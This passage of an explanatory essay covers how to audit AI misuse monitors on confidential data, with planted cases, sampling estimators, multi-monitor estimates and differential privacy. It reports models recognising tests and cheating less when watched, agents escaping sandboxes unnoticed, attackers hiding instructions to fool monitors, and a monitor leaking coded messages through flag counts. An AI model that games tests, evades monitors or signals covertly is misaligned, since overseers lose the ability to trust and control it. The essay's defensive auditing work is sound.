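*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes STRIDE, a process for making synthetic transcripts more convincing. One language model writes a transcript in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights. A second model judges whether the transcript looks realistic, and the process revises it until it passes a threshold. The revisions add the small failures and recoveries that real work contains. This seems a sensible way to remove obvious flaws, but a transcript that convinces the second model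 may not resemble the bank's conversations, which that model has never seen.

A stricter check would use the real conversations without showing them to the auditor. A program inside the bank's storage could give a model equal numbers of planted violations and real ones that the bank's analysts have confirmed, and have the model label each as planted or real. Only the share of correct answers would leave the storage. A share close to 50% would mean that the model could not tell them apart. Most of the confirmed cases would be ones that the monitor caught, so even a good result would be weak evidence that the planted cases resemble the violations it missed.

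Realistic tests have proved hard to write even for people who can see real data. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether models could distinguish simulated research tasks from real use. In later tests that included Claude Opus 4.7, AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell the two apart when asked.

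Overseers can also try the monitor on real violations found in other ways, such as a stolen key that the bank noticed because of an unusual bill. A program would report only whether the monitor had flagged them. AISI did much the same with a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. Its staff collected examples by hand, used them to estimate how many the monitor missed, and reported the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Such examples are usually few, and they tend to be ones that people notice easily. Estimating the monitor's errors on a random sample of the bank's own data avoids that bias, but someone has to label the sample.

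### Lessons from airports and warhead inspection

Airports have long tested human screeners with planted cases. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the procedure that American airports were then introducing. A screener who sees a weapon presses a button, and the system shows whether the image was planted. If it wasn't, the security team treats the weapon as a real threat.

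Because the screener responds before learning the answer, the test measures ordinary work, and no real weapon is dismissed as a drill. The bank's analysts could handle planted alerts in the same way. Planted images also help screeners stay attentive. Real weapons seldom appear, so screeners otherwise get almost no feedback, and people miss more threats when threats are rare. Analysts who find that six alerts in seven are false may have a similar problem.

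*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until there are enough to analyse, and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners need to find. It also recommends allowing for what makes an image difficult, such as the angle of the weapon and the clutter around it. A bank that ranked its analysts on a few planted alerts each would mostly measure luck and the difficulty of the alerts.

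In a simulated screening task with images from one international airport, about one in six planted images had visible flaws. Screeners found weapons more easily when they fitted badly with the other items in the bag, though the flaws mattered little compared with other influences on detection. This is encouraging for planted conversations, because a test can contain recognisable fakes and still give a roughly correct result. However, overseers still have to measure the size of the error, and a language model may be much better than a tired screener at using such flaws to spot fakes.

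The airport method also suggests a way to make better planted cases. The auditor could write a short violating passage instead of a whole conversation, and a program could insert it into copies of real, harmless conversations inside the bank's storage. The auditor would never see the surrounding text. The passage might not fit the conversation, like a gun floating above the clothes in a suitcase, so the program would have to choose places where it made sense.

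Nuclear inspectors face a restriction closer to the one the overseers face. An instrument can help confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed readings could reveal the weapon's design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector, who sees only coloured lights for yes or no. Russian and American laboratories developed one such instrument, the AVNG, with an open mode for unclassified material and a secure mode for classified material. Inspectors can measure a source whose contents they know and check that the lights are right, which gives them some reason to trust the lights when they aren't allowed to see the readings.

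Inspectors still have to worry about a hidden switch that turns the instrument's light green whenever the host country wants. One precaution is to build several identical instruments and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Overseers of an AI monitor can use attestation to check that the monitor they tested is the one reading the bank's data. But the same software can behave differently in testing and in real use if something in the text reveals that it is a test.

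### Tests that the monitor recognises

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warned that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. On test recognition, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

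A model that suspects it is being tested can behave differently, though it doesn't always. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The size of the drop may not be typical, because peralice spent a couple of days on the work and tried only one added sentence, as such measurements are expensive.

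These experiments tested models doing tasks, whereas a monitor only reads and judges. But many monitors are also language models and could pick up the same clues. A monitor that applied its rule more strictly during tests would look better than it is. It could also look worse than it is if it treated an artificial conversation as role-play and let it pass.

An auditor can look for either effect by planting pairs of conversations that contain the same violation. One conversation in each pair also contains a clue that it is invented, such as an account name that sounds like a test or a remark that this is an exercise. If the monitor flags the two versions at different rates, recognition affects its decisions, and the auditor should distrust the reported recall. Equal rates are weaker evidence that recognition has no effect, because the monitor may be reacting to clues that the auditor missed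 in both versions.

### Keeping the cases secret from the developer

A developer who knows the test questions can spoil the test without meaning to. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain that test questions can end up in a model's training data, after which a good score may reflect memorization. A developer who knows only how the auditor scores the test still has a reason to build a system that satisfies the scoring. Some test sets are also dangerous, because a realistic question about weapons may contain information that should not spread.

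The developer has secrets too, including the model's weights and the details of its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to hide. They argue that current arrangements for outside testing neglect the auditor's privacy. When an auditor tests a model over the internet, the questions go to the developer's computers. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to test Fable 5 under the 30-day retention rule because of this issue.

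If Anthropic's staff can't read the bank's conversations, they also can't read the test conversations planted among them, which happens to protect the auditor. They might still learn which accounts are test accounts, so the bank should share that list only with the auditor. Where the overseers are Anthropic's own employees, different people should write the cases and build the monitor.

Engineers need to see some missed cases to fix the monitor, so the auditor can't keep them all secret. The auditor could hand over half of the cases and keep the rest. Suppose recall on the disclosed half rises from 80% to 98% after the repair, while recall on the secret half stays at 80%. The engineers have then taught the monitor to catch the disclosed cases without fixing the underlying weakness. Each disclosure uses up some cases, so the auditor will need new ones every time.

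### Attacks on the monitor

The discussion so far has assumed that violators ignore the monitor, but a determined one will try to defeat it. A language model receives its instructions and the conversation it screens as a single text, so an attacker can hide instructions in the conversation that tell the monitor to treat the conversation as harmless. Attackers can also disguise their requests, spread them across accounts, or trigger false alerts to hide real ones. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, advises treating everything that a possibly hostile AI system writes as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure. The same advice applies to text from a hostile person.

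Auditors can also use pairs to test whether hidden instructions affect the monitor, by planting the same violation with and without the instructions. They should report recall under attack separately from recall on easy cases, because a combined average depends on how many of each they wrote.

If a monitor has 80% recall and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries three times has about a 49% chance of getting past it at least once. But those three attempts would also produce 2.4 flags on average, and somebody might act on them. An attacker who can rehearse on a private copy of the monitor avoids that risk, so a realistic red team needs time and good access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that a member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic fixed some of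 them, and left the details of known weaknesses out of the public report so they wouldn't enter search engines or training data.

When the violator is an AI agent, old test cases quickly become less useful. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with below 15% for earlier models. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts where escape required the most complicated actions. An auditor who planted only attacks by earlier models would still have overestimated the monitor's recall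 against Mythos 5.2.

### Test material that is a crime to possess

Inventing the data does not always avoid the legal problem. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating or possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime in the UK even if a computer generated it. An auditor who produced such images to test a monitor would be committing that crime.

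The Act makes it illegal to possess an AI model adapted to produce these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also lets ministers give authorised testers a defence when they need such a model for a proper purpose, such as finding out what it can do. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of bodies that ministers could authorise, and a government memorandum to the UK Parliament adds officials in government departments. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the government widened the defence to cover tests for other harms, and that it applies throughout the UK.

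The defence depends on regulations, and under *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 255* (2026), ministers decide when most of the Act takes effect. The published explanations are mainly about testing what AI models can generate. A company that wants to test a detector would need to confirm that its authorisation covers this before it makes or acquires any images.

A monitor that only compares files with a list of known images allows a simpler test. The people who maintain the list can add the fingerprint of a harmless photograph, and the auditor can then upload that photograph through a test account. If an alert arrives, the storage, comparison and reporting all work. Antivirus engineers do something similar with a harmless file that their programs, by convention, treat as a virus. This method cannot test a monitor that has to judge new images. Somebody with legal authority has to test that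 kind of monitor with the real material.

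## Estimating error rates on the confidential data

Planted cases show how often a monitor catches violations that an auditor invented. To find out how often it catches real ones, someone has to determine what the confidential data contains. Someone legally allowed to read the data, such as an analyst at the bank, can label a sample and report only the totals. Other methods replace some or all of those labels with comparisons between AI systems.

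### Why a random sample finds so few misses

In the running example, the bank's analysts can confirm the monitor's 160 correct flags by reading the flagged conversations. The overseers still need an estimate of how many of the 998,840 conversations it let through were harmful. The true number is 40.

If the analysts read 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they will find 0.12 harmful ones on average. Nearly nine in ten such samples will contain none. If a sample contains one, the analysts would estimate about 333 misses, because each sampled conversation represents about 333 in the whole set.

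Finding no violations in a random sample still limits how many the monitor is likely to have missed. If a share q of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 conversations. Analysts who find nothing in a sample of that size can therefore say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed fewer than about 1,000 violations. Since it caught 160, its recall could still be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

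Larger samples improve the estimate only slowly. To find ten of the 40 misses, the analysts would have to read about 250,000 conversations. At a minute each, that is roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

### Sampling by the monitor's score

Many monitors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. A good share of the misses probably scored just below it, so analysts will find more of them by reading mostly high-scoring conversations. They then have to correct for having looked harder there. Let π_i be the probability that conversation i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if the analyst judges it harmful and 0 if not. The estimated number of misses is

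M = Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum covers the conversations in the sample. A harmful conversation that had one chance in five of being chosen counts as five. Averaged over many samples, the estimate equals the true number, provided that every unflagged conversation had some chance of selection.

Here is one way to spend the same 3,000 readings, if 30 of the 40 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations:

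| Unflagged conversations | Number | Misses among them | Analysts read | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 6 | 5 |
| All others | 988,840 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 989 |

A typical sample contains six misses from the first group and none from the second. The estimate is then 30 misses and a recall of 84%, close to the true 80%. About one sample in a hundred also contains a low-scoring miss, which adds 989 misses to the estimate and lowers the estimated recall to 14%. An analyst who mistakes one harmless low-scoring conversation for a violation has the same effect on the estimate, so a second person should check every apparent violation in that group.

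The method's accuracy depends on how well the score separates misses from harmless conversations. If all 40 misses were in the high-scoring group, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 13 misses, compared with 115 for the plain random sample. But a monitor that understands no Portuguese may give harmful Portuguese conversations the same low scores as harmless ones, and analysts sampling by score would then be less likely to read them. If the analysts read 1,000 low-scoring conversations and find no misses, that group could still contain nearly 3,000, which is a weaker guarantee than the plain sample gave.

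In theory, sampling is most efficient when a conversation's chance of being read is proportional to the square root of its chance of being harmful. A conversation 100 times as likely to be harmful should be ten times as likely to be read, so some of the reading always goes to conversations that are probably harmless. The overseers can supply the random numbers after the monitor has fixed its scores, which prevents the bank or the provider from influencing which conversations are read.

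### How courts check document-sorting software

Technology-assisted review in American lawsuits raises the same problem. Software learns from lawyers' examples which documents are likely to be relevant to the other side's requests, and the other side isn't allowed to read the documents the software leaves out.

Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a detailed way of checking such a review. Gilbert was the magistrate judge in a price-fixing case against chicken producers, and the order also carries the name of Maura Grossman, the special master whom the court had appointed to handle technical disputes. When a company believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it has to do the following:

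1. It divides its documents into those it judged relevant, those a person read and judged irrelevant, and those the software excluded before anyone read them.
2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups.
3. It mixes them into a single set of 3,000 and removes every sign of where each came from. A lawyer who knows the case then labels them all again.
4. It estimates recall from the new labels.
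5. It gives the opponent and the special master the estimate, a table with the group and new label of each sampled document, and a copy of every relevant document that the review had missed, unless legal privilege protects it.

The recall estimate scales each sample up to the size of its group. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
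|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Judged irrelevant by a person | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 10,000 + 10,000), or 82%. Chance variation in the last sample alone could move this estimate between about 78% and 85%.

Gilbert treats an estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review but does not make it a pass mark. A company may have done enough with a lower figure if the documents it missed are duplicates or marginal, and may have to continue with a higher one if they are new and important. If the two sides disagree, the special master decides. The protocol also applies when people did all the sorting. The company then samples 2,500 of the documents they rejected. Human reviewers miss things too, and a lawyer who knew that a document had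 been rejected might be inclined to reject it again.

A bank could use the same blind review, mixing flagged and unflagged conversations before its analysts see them, but it would need a much larger sample. Two thousand of the bank's unflagged conversations would contain 0.08 misses on average, whereas the sample of that size in the example above contains 20 relevant documents. Tradennick and Pickens, who have written about validating these reviews, note that proving adequate recall is especially difficult when relevant documents are rare.

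The protocol also depends heavily on trust. The lawyer who relabels the sample works for the side that holds the documents and may have taken part in the original review. If that lawyer wrongly calls a document irrelevant, the opponent sees only a line in a table, not the document. The protocol assumes that the collection was complete before sampling began. It also requires showing the opponent the relevant documents that the review missed, which is acceptable in a lawsuit because the opponent was already entitled to them. Anthropic or OpenAI would have no such right to the bank's missed conversations.

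Courts have continued to use the approach, but agreeing on a formula for recall evidently does not settle who gets to design the search. A protocol filed in another federal case in June 2020 repeats much of the wording, including the table, the copies of missed documents and the recall estimate. In a lawsuit against Dow, Huntsman, Wanhua and other chemical companies, the plaintiffs asked the court to impose particular search terms and software methods. The companies asked for an order protecting their own choices, and the court appointed a special master to recommend an answer.

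### Sending the test to the data

An outside auditor can estimate the monitor's error rates without receiving the documents. The auditor writes a test program, and the data holder runs it on its own computers and returns only the scores. The MedPerf platform does this for AI models in medicine. A hospital runs the model on its own patients' records and returns measures of the model's performance, while the records stay in the hospital.

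OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried the approach with technology companies. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 pilot at the French video platform Dailymotion. The company loaded data about its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, onto a secure server. It gave outside researchers mock data for writing and debugging their code. The researchers then submitted a program to test whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos, and Dailymotion reviewed the program and let it run. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive content.

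The UK government's case study *OpenMined* adds that four researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn during this project. The first researcher gathered basic statistics, and the others built their studies on them. Each company set a limit on how much the answers could reveal about individuals, and the software enforced it. When the case study was published, the software was not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help.

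A later trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) let the evaluator bring secret data as well. A secure enclave held the model Anthropic provided and the institute's biology questions, and ran only code that both had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was set up. But the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the questions were public too, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any real secret at risk. Beers and Toner expect using the procedure on the largest models to require significant further engineering.

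For the bank, an auditor's program could draw the sample, show it to an analyst in random order and return four counts: harmful conversations the monitor flagged, harmful ones it missed, harmless ones it flagged and harmless ones it passed. The analyst would still have to label the conversations, because they have no existing labels like the suggestiveness scores of Dailymotion's videos.

The data holder can also veto the auditor's questions. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the company could approve or refuse every question, and Beers and Toner suggest legislation for cases where a company refuses important ones. A bank that suspected an answer would be embarrassing might find fault with the auditor's code as a pretext for refusing.

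An auditor negotiating for access may gain more from extra labelled data than from seeing the monitor's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Extra data and computing power improved those estimates more than access to the classifier's internals did. Access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect when a developer passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one.

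An error rate is an average, like the gap in the first task, so the finding probably carries over to some extent. But the classifiers in both tasks were small, and those in the first took only five input features each, so a monitor that reads whole conversations could behave differently.

### Measuring a detector of child abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images of child sexual abuse. Developers of such tools have published little about how well they work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material and notes that companies have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses when the underlying data is illegal to possess. OpenAI published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how it performs. The card is the first for a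 classifier of this kind, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST provides free safety software and helps OpenAI distribute the classifier.

OpenAI's model card, released on November 16 (OpenAI, 2026), reports offline and online evaluations separately. For training and testing, OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of this material. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCMEC's involvement gave OpenAI access-controlled data from past cases. When the status of images is already known, a program can calculate recall, and the public can read the percentages without anyone else seeing an image.

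The most troubling result is that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test set resembles real material, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed. ROOST reports that the classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children and that nobody has tested it on video. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers publish no comparable figures, so their classifiers may be better or worse.

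An overall recall figure would have hidden these gaps. The tags let people who may not view the images find out where the classifier fails, but not why. A program in the bank's storage could break down the monitor's recall in the same way, by language, department or type of attack, if the analysts had labelled enough violations of each kind.

Precision on a test set, like precision on planted cases, can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. ROOST notes that the card includes this warning.

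OpenAI therefore also ran the classifier on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If it finds roughly the same number with 52% as many flags, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which fits OpenAI's "about twice".

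Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results as well:

- Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were new abuse images.
- At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The figures from fal and invideo AI describe what happened after a flag, so they reflect precision. They differ partly because one counts bans and the other counts confirmed images. Only SafetyKit's figure measures recall, and it covers one category. None of these figures shows how many abusive photographs pass through a live service unnoticed. OpenAI's comparison with its older tool doesn't either, because it leaves out images that both tools miss.

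ROOST reports that the card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. An organisation legally allowed to hold the images could run every company's classifier on the same set and publish the scores, which would at least let people compare the classifiers.

### Estimating misses from two monitors

Overseers can estimate how many violations two monitors both missed using the same reasoning ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If half of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

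Suppose the bank runs a second monitor on the same conversations, and its analysts read everything that either monitor flags. They confirm 160 catches by the first monitor and 100 by the second, with 80 conversations on both lists. The second monitor caught 80 of the first one's 160, or half. If it also catches half of all violations, its 100 catches imply that there are

160 × 100 / 80 = 200

violations altogether. The first monitor's recall is then 80%. Together the monitors found 160 + 100 − 80 = 180 violations, so about 20 escaped both, and the analysts have estimated that number without opening a single conversation that both monitors passed. A standard formula for the effect of chance gives a range of roughly 186 to 214 violations.

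That narrow range depends on the monitors making their mistakes independently, so that a violation the first one missed is no harder than average for the second to catch. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to meet this condition. If there were another 200 violations in coded language that neither monitor understands, the three counts would still be 160, 100 and 80 and the estimate would still be 200, but the true number would be 400 and the first monitor's recall would be 40%. The estimate is too low when the monitors tend to catch the same easy cases, which increases their overlap, and too high when they specialise in different kinds of violation, which reduces it.

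Overseers can reduce the problem by pairing systems that use different evidence. A monitor that reads conversations might share few blind spots with one that looks for logins from unfamiliar places or sudden jumps in the bill.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a repeated search of this general kind, on transcripts that the company's own staff may read. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had left out, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no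 others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The people who designed the second search also knew about the four. The review relied on Claude's judgement, so both searches could have missed the kinds of incidents that Claude tends to overlook.

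### Using agreement in place of labels

The calculation with two monitors still needs analysts to confirm the flags. With three monitors, overseers can in principle do without any human labels.

Three monitors sort the conversations into eight groups, from those that none of them flags to those that all of them flag. The eight shares add up to 100%, so they supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share h of conversations that are harmful, the three monitors' recalls (r₁, r₂, r₃) and their false positive rates (f₁, f₂, f₃). If the monitors err independently, each group gives an equation. For the conversations that all three flag, it is

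share = h × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ + (1 − h) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

With a single monitor, the overseers had one equation and three unknowns. A computer can usually solve the equations from multiple monitors together, provided each monitor flags harmful conversations more often than harmless ones. The bank would need to release only eight counts.

The weak point is again the independence assumption, and here the data give no way to detect a violation, because seven unknowns can usually be adjusted to fit seven numbers whether or not it holds. A fourth monitor would give 15 numbers and nine unknowns, which leaves some room to notice a poor fit.

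The calculation finds the hidden division of the conversations that best explains why the monitors agree, which may not be the division between harmful and harmless ones. If all three monitors mistake the same 500 conversations about security training for attacks, the calculation will tend to count those conversations as violations and the monitors' flags as correct. Someone has to read at least a few conversations from each group to find out what the monitors are agreeing about.

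### Using a stronger AI as the judge

Developers often measure a cheap monitor against a more capable AI system, whose decisions they treat as correct. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. In their method, Claude assesses its own conversations, prompted by a short instruction after each reply. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

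The check needs little extra computing because Claude has just processed the whole conversation. The increase is less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. 凤凰网 presents the 78% as the share of potential violations caught. It is the share of another AI's flags, and the true recall could be quite different. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations and self-assessment flags 78 of them:

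| If the stronger classifier | Real violations | Caught by self-assessment | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is always right | 100 | 78 | 78% |
| Misses another 100 violations that self-assessment also misses | 200 | 78 | 39% |
| Is wrong about the 22 that self-assessment passed | 78 | 78 | 100% |

The false positive rate has the same defect. Some conversations that count as false alarms may be violations that the stronger classifier missed.

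Anthropic's method of training self-assessment makes shared mistakes more likely. 凤凰网 reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments from which Claude learned, and that later training rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier that supplied the reference answers is also a version of Claude, close agreement with those answers partly measures how well one Claude model imitates another. Recall also rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest at the same false positive rate. This may be because larger models understand misuse better or because they reproduce Claude Mythos Preview's judgments more closely.

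One experiment suggests that detection doesn't depend only on memorised categories. The researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and detection of the missing category hardly fell. For fraud, recall stayed at 80% or above.

Results outside the test are also encouraging. Self-assessment has been running since June, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with exposing large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网 reports that in one case it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic sent the evidence to NCMEC. Such discoveries show that the other methods had gaps, but they don't indicate how much misuse self-assessment misses.

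A false positive rate of 1% would also be a heavy burden at the bank. It would produce about 10,000 false flags in a million conversations, ten times as many as the monitor in the running example. If self-assessment caught 156 of the 200 violations, only about one flag in 65 would be correct. Anthropic reduces the load by grouping flags by organisation every night and sending its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in a day.

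O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that the method asks a model to report on an answer it has just given. A prompt that persuaded Claude to help an attacker may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less, but the attacker has not already persuaded it. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check. The objection implies that recall on ordinary misuse may be a poor predictor of recall on successful attacks, where a miss matters most.

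A stronger AI may be more useful for choosing which conversations the analysts read than for replacing the analysts. The bank could run this AI as a judge inside its own storage and set the sampling probabilities from the judge's scores instead of the monitor's. This would help because the judge can give a high score to a conversation that the monitor confidently passed. Suppose 35 of the 40 misses are among the 5,000 unflagged conversations with the judge's highest scores. Analysts who read 2,000 of those would find about 14 misses, each counting as 2.5, and would estimate 35. The other five would be scattered among more than 990,000 conversations that both systems scored as harmless. If the analysts read another thousand of these, they would have about a one in 200 chance of finding any of the five.

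## Limiting what audit results reveal

Analysts can label a sample of the bank's conversations and send the overseers only the totals. Those totals can still reveal what one customer did, and a dishonest monitor can hide a message in them.

### How harmless-looking numbers leak

Suppose a provider tells its overseers each month how many of its current customers have ever had a confirmed violation. In May the count is 14 of 60. In June, after one law firm has cancelled its contract and nobody has joined, the count is 13 of 59. A customer with a past violation stays in the count until it leaves, so the law firm must have had one. Anyone who has both reports and knows which firm left can work this out, though neither report alone is enough.

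Withholding small numbers does not reliably prevent this. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a group of 100 conversations, 70% with low user frustration and 29% with medium. Even if the report omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone identify a person or organisation. That would be more likely if the 100 conversations came from one department of a bank and the missing category was data theft.

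An attacker who can add data of their own can learn more. A Google system that analyses data from people's phones automatically sets a cap on how many categories each upload may count towards. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain how a careless version of that step would leak private information. Suppose the system sorts 100 uploads by their number of categories, from lowest to highest, and uses the 83rd number as the cap. Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". If the attacker adds 82 uploads with one category and 17 with two, the cap will equal Alice's number of categories, so a cap of two reveals that her upload belongs to "embarrassing". To prevent this, Google's system adds random noise when it sets the cap.

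### Messages hidden in flags

The LessWrong reader's code, in which a false alarm signals a secret, could be made harder to notice. Suppose a monitor that reads conversations together notices that the bank is planning a takeover. If the week's total number of flags would be odd, the monitor adds a false one to make it even. Anyone who knows the code can tell from the total whether a takeover is planned, while the bank's analysts see at most one more false alarm among a thousand.

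The size of the output limits how much a monitor can pass on in this way. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question.

| What leaves the bank after one run | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 bit |
| A count between 0 and 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |
| A list showing which 1,000 of a million conversations the monitor wrongly flagged | About 11,400 bits, or 1,400 characters of text |

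Ordinary code can enforce the limit on a result's length by refusing to release anything longer, so the limit holds whatever the monitor does. The signed plan can require such code. But leaks add up across runs, and a thousand yes-or-no runs can leak up to a thousand bits. Each run must also have no other visible outcome, because the monitor could otherwise signal by finishing late or failing with an error. Limiting the result's size doesn't limit its importance, since one bit is enough to reveal the takeover.

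The same reader suggested using five models, built by five auditing companies in five countries, and releasing a flag only if a majority agrees. At least three models would have to collude to raise false flags at will. A single dishonest model could still decide the result when the other four were split, so it could send coded messages, more slowly, through its votes on borderline conversations. The vote would take about five times as much computing but might improve accuracy. If each model caught 80% of violations and their errors were independent, a majority would catch 94%, though the gain would be smaller for models trained on similar text.

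### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record, which a program achieves by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and let M be the program that produces the result. For every set E of possible results,

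Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, such as 1 in 100,000. In the simplest version, δ is zero.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with the record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the record was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) lists typical values of ε from 0.01 to about 1.1, but notes that real systems go up to 10 and that Apple reports using 4 or 8. With ε = 4, the same person could become up to 98% sure, and with ε = 8, up to 99.97%. These are worst cases, and a real attacker would usually learn less.

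The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to protect a count. It adds a random number z, drawn with probability density

(ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|z| / Δ)

where Δ is the most that one protected record, or one protected customer, can change the count. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ / ε.

Suppose the million conversations in the running example come from many customers of one provider, each with at most 50. The provider wants to publish the number of correct flags, 160, with ε = 1. The noise depends on what it wants to protect:

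| What the provider protects | Δ | Typical noise | Range for 95% of published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | 1.4 | 157 to 163 |
| One customer with up to 50 conversations | 50 | 71 | 10 to 310 |

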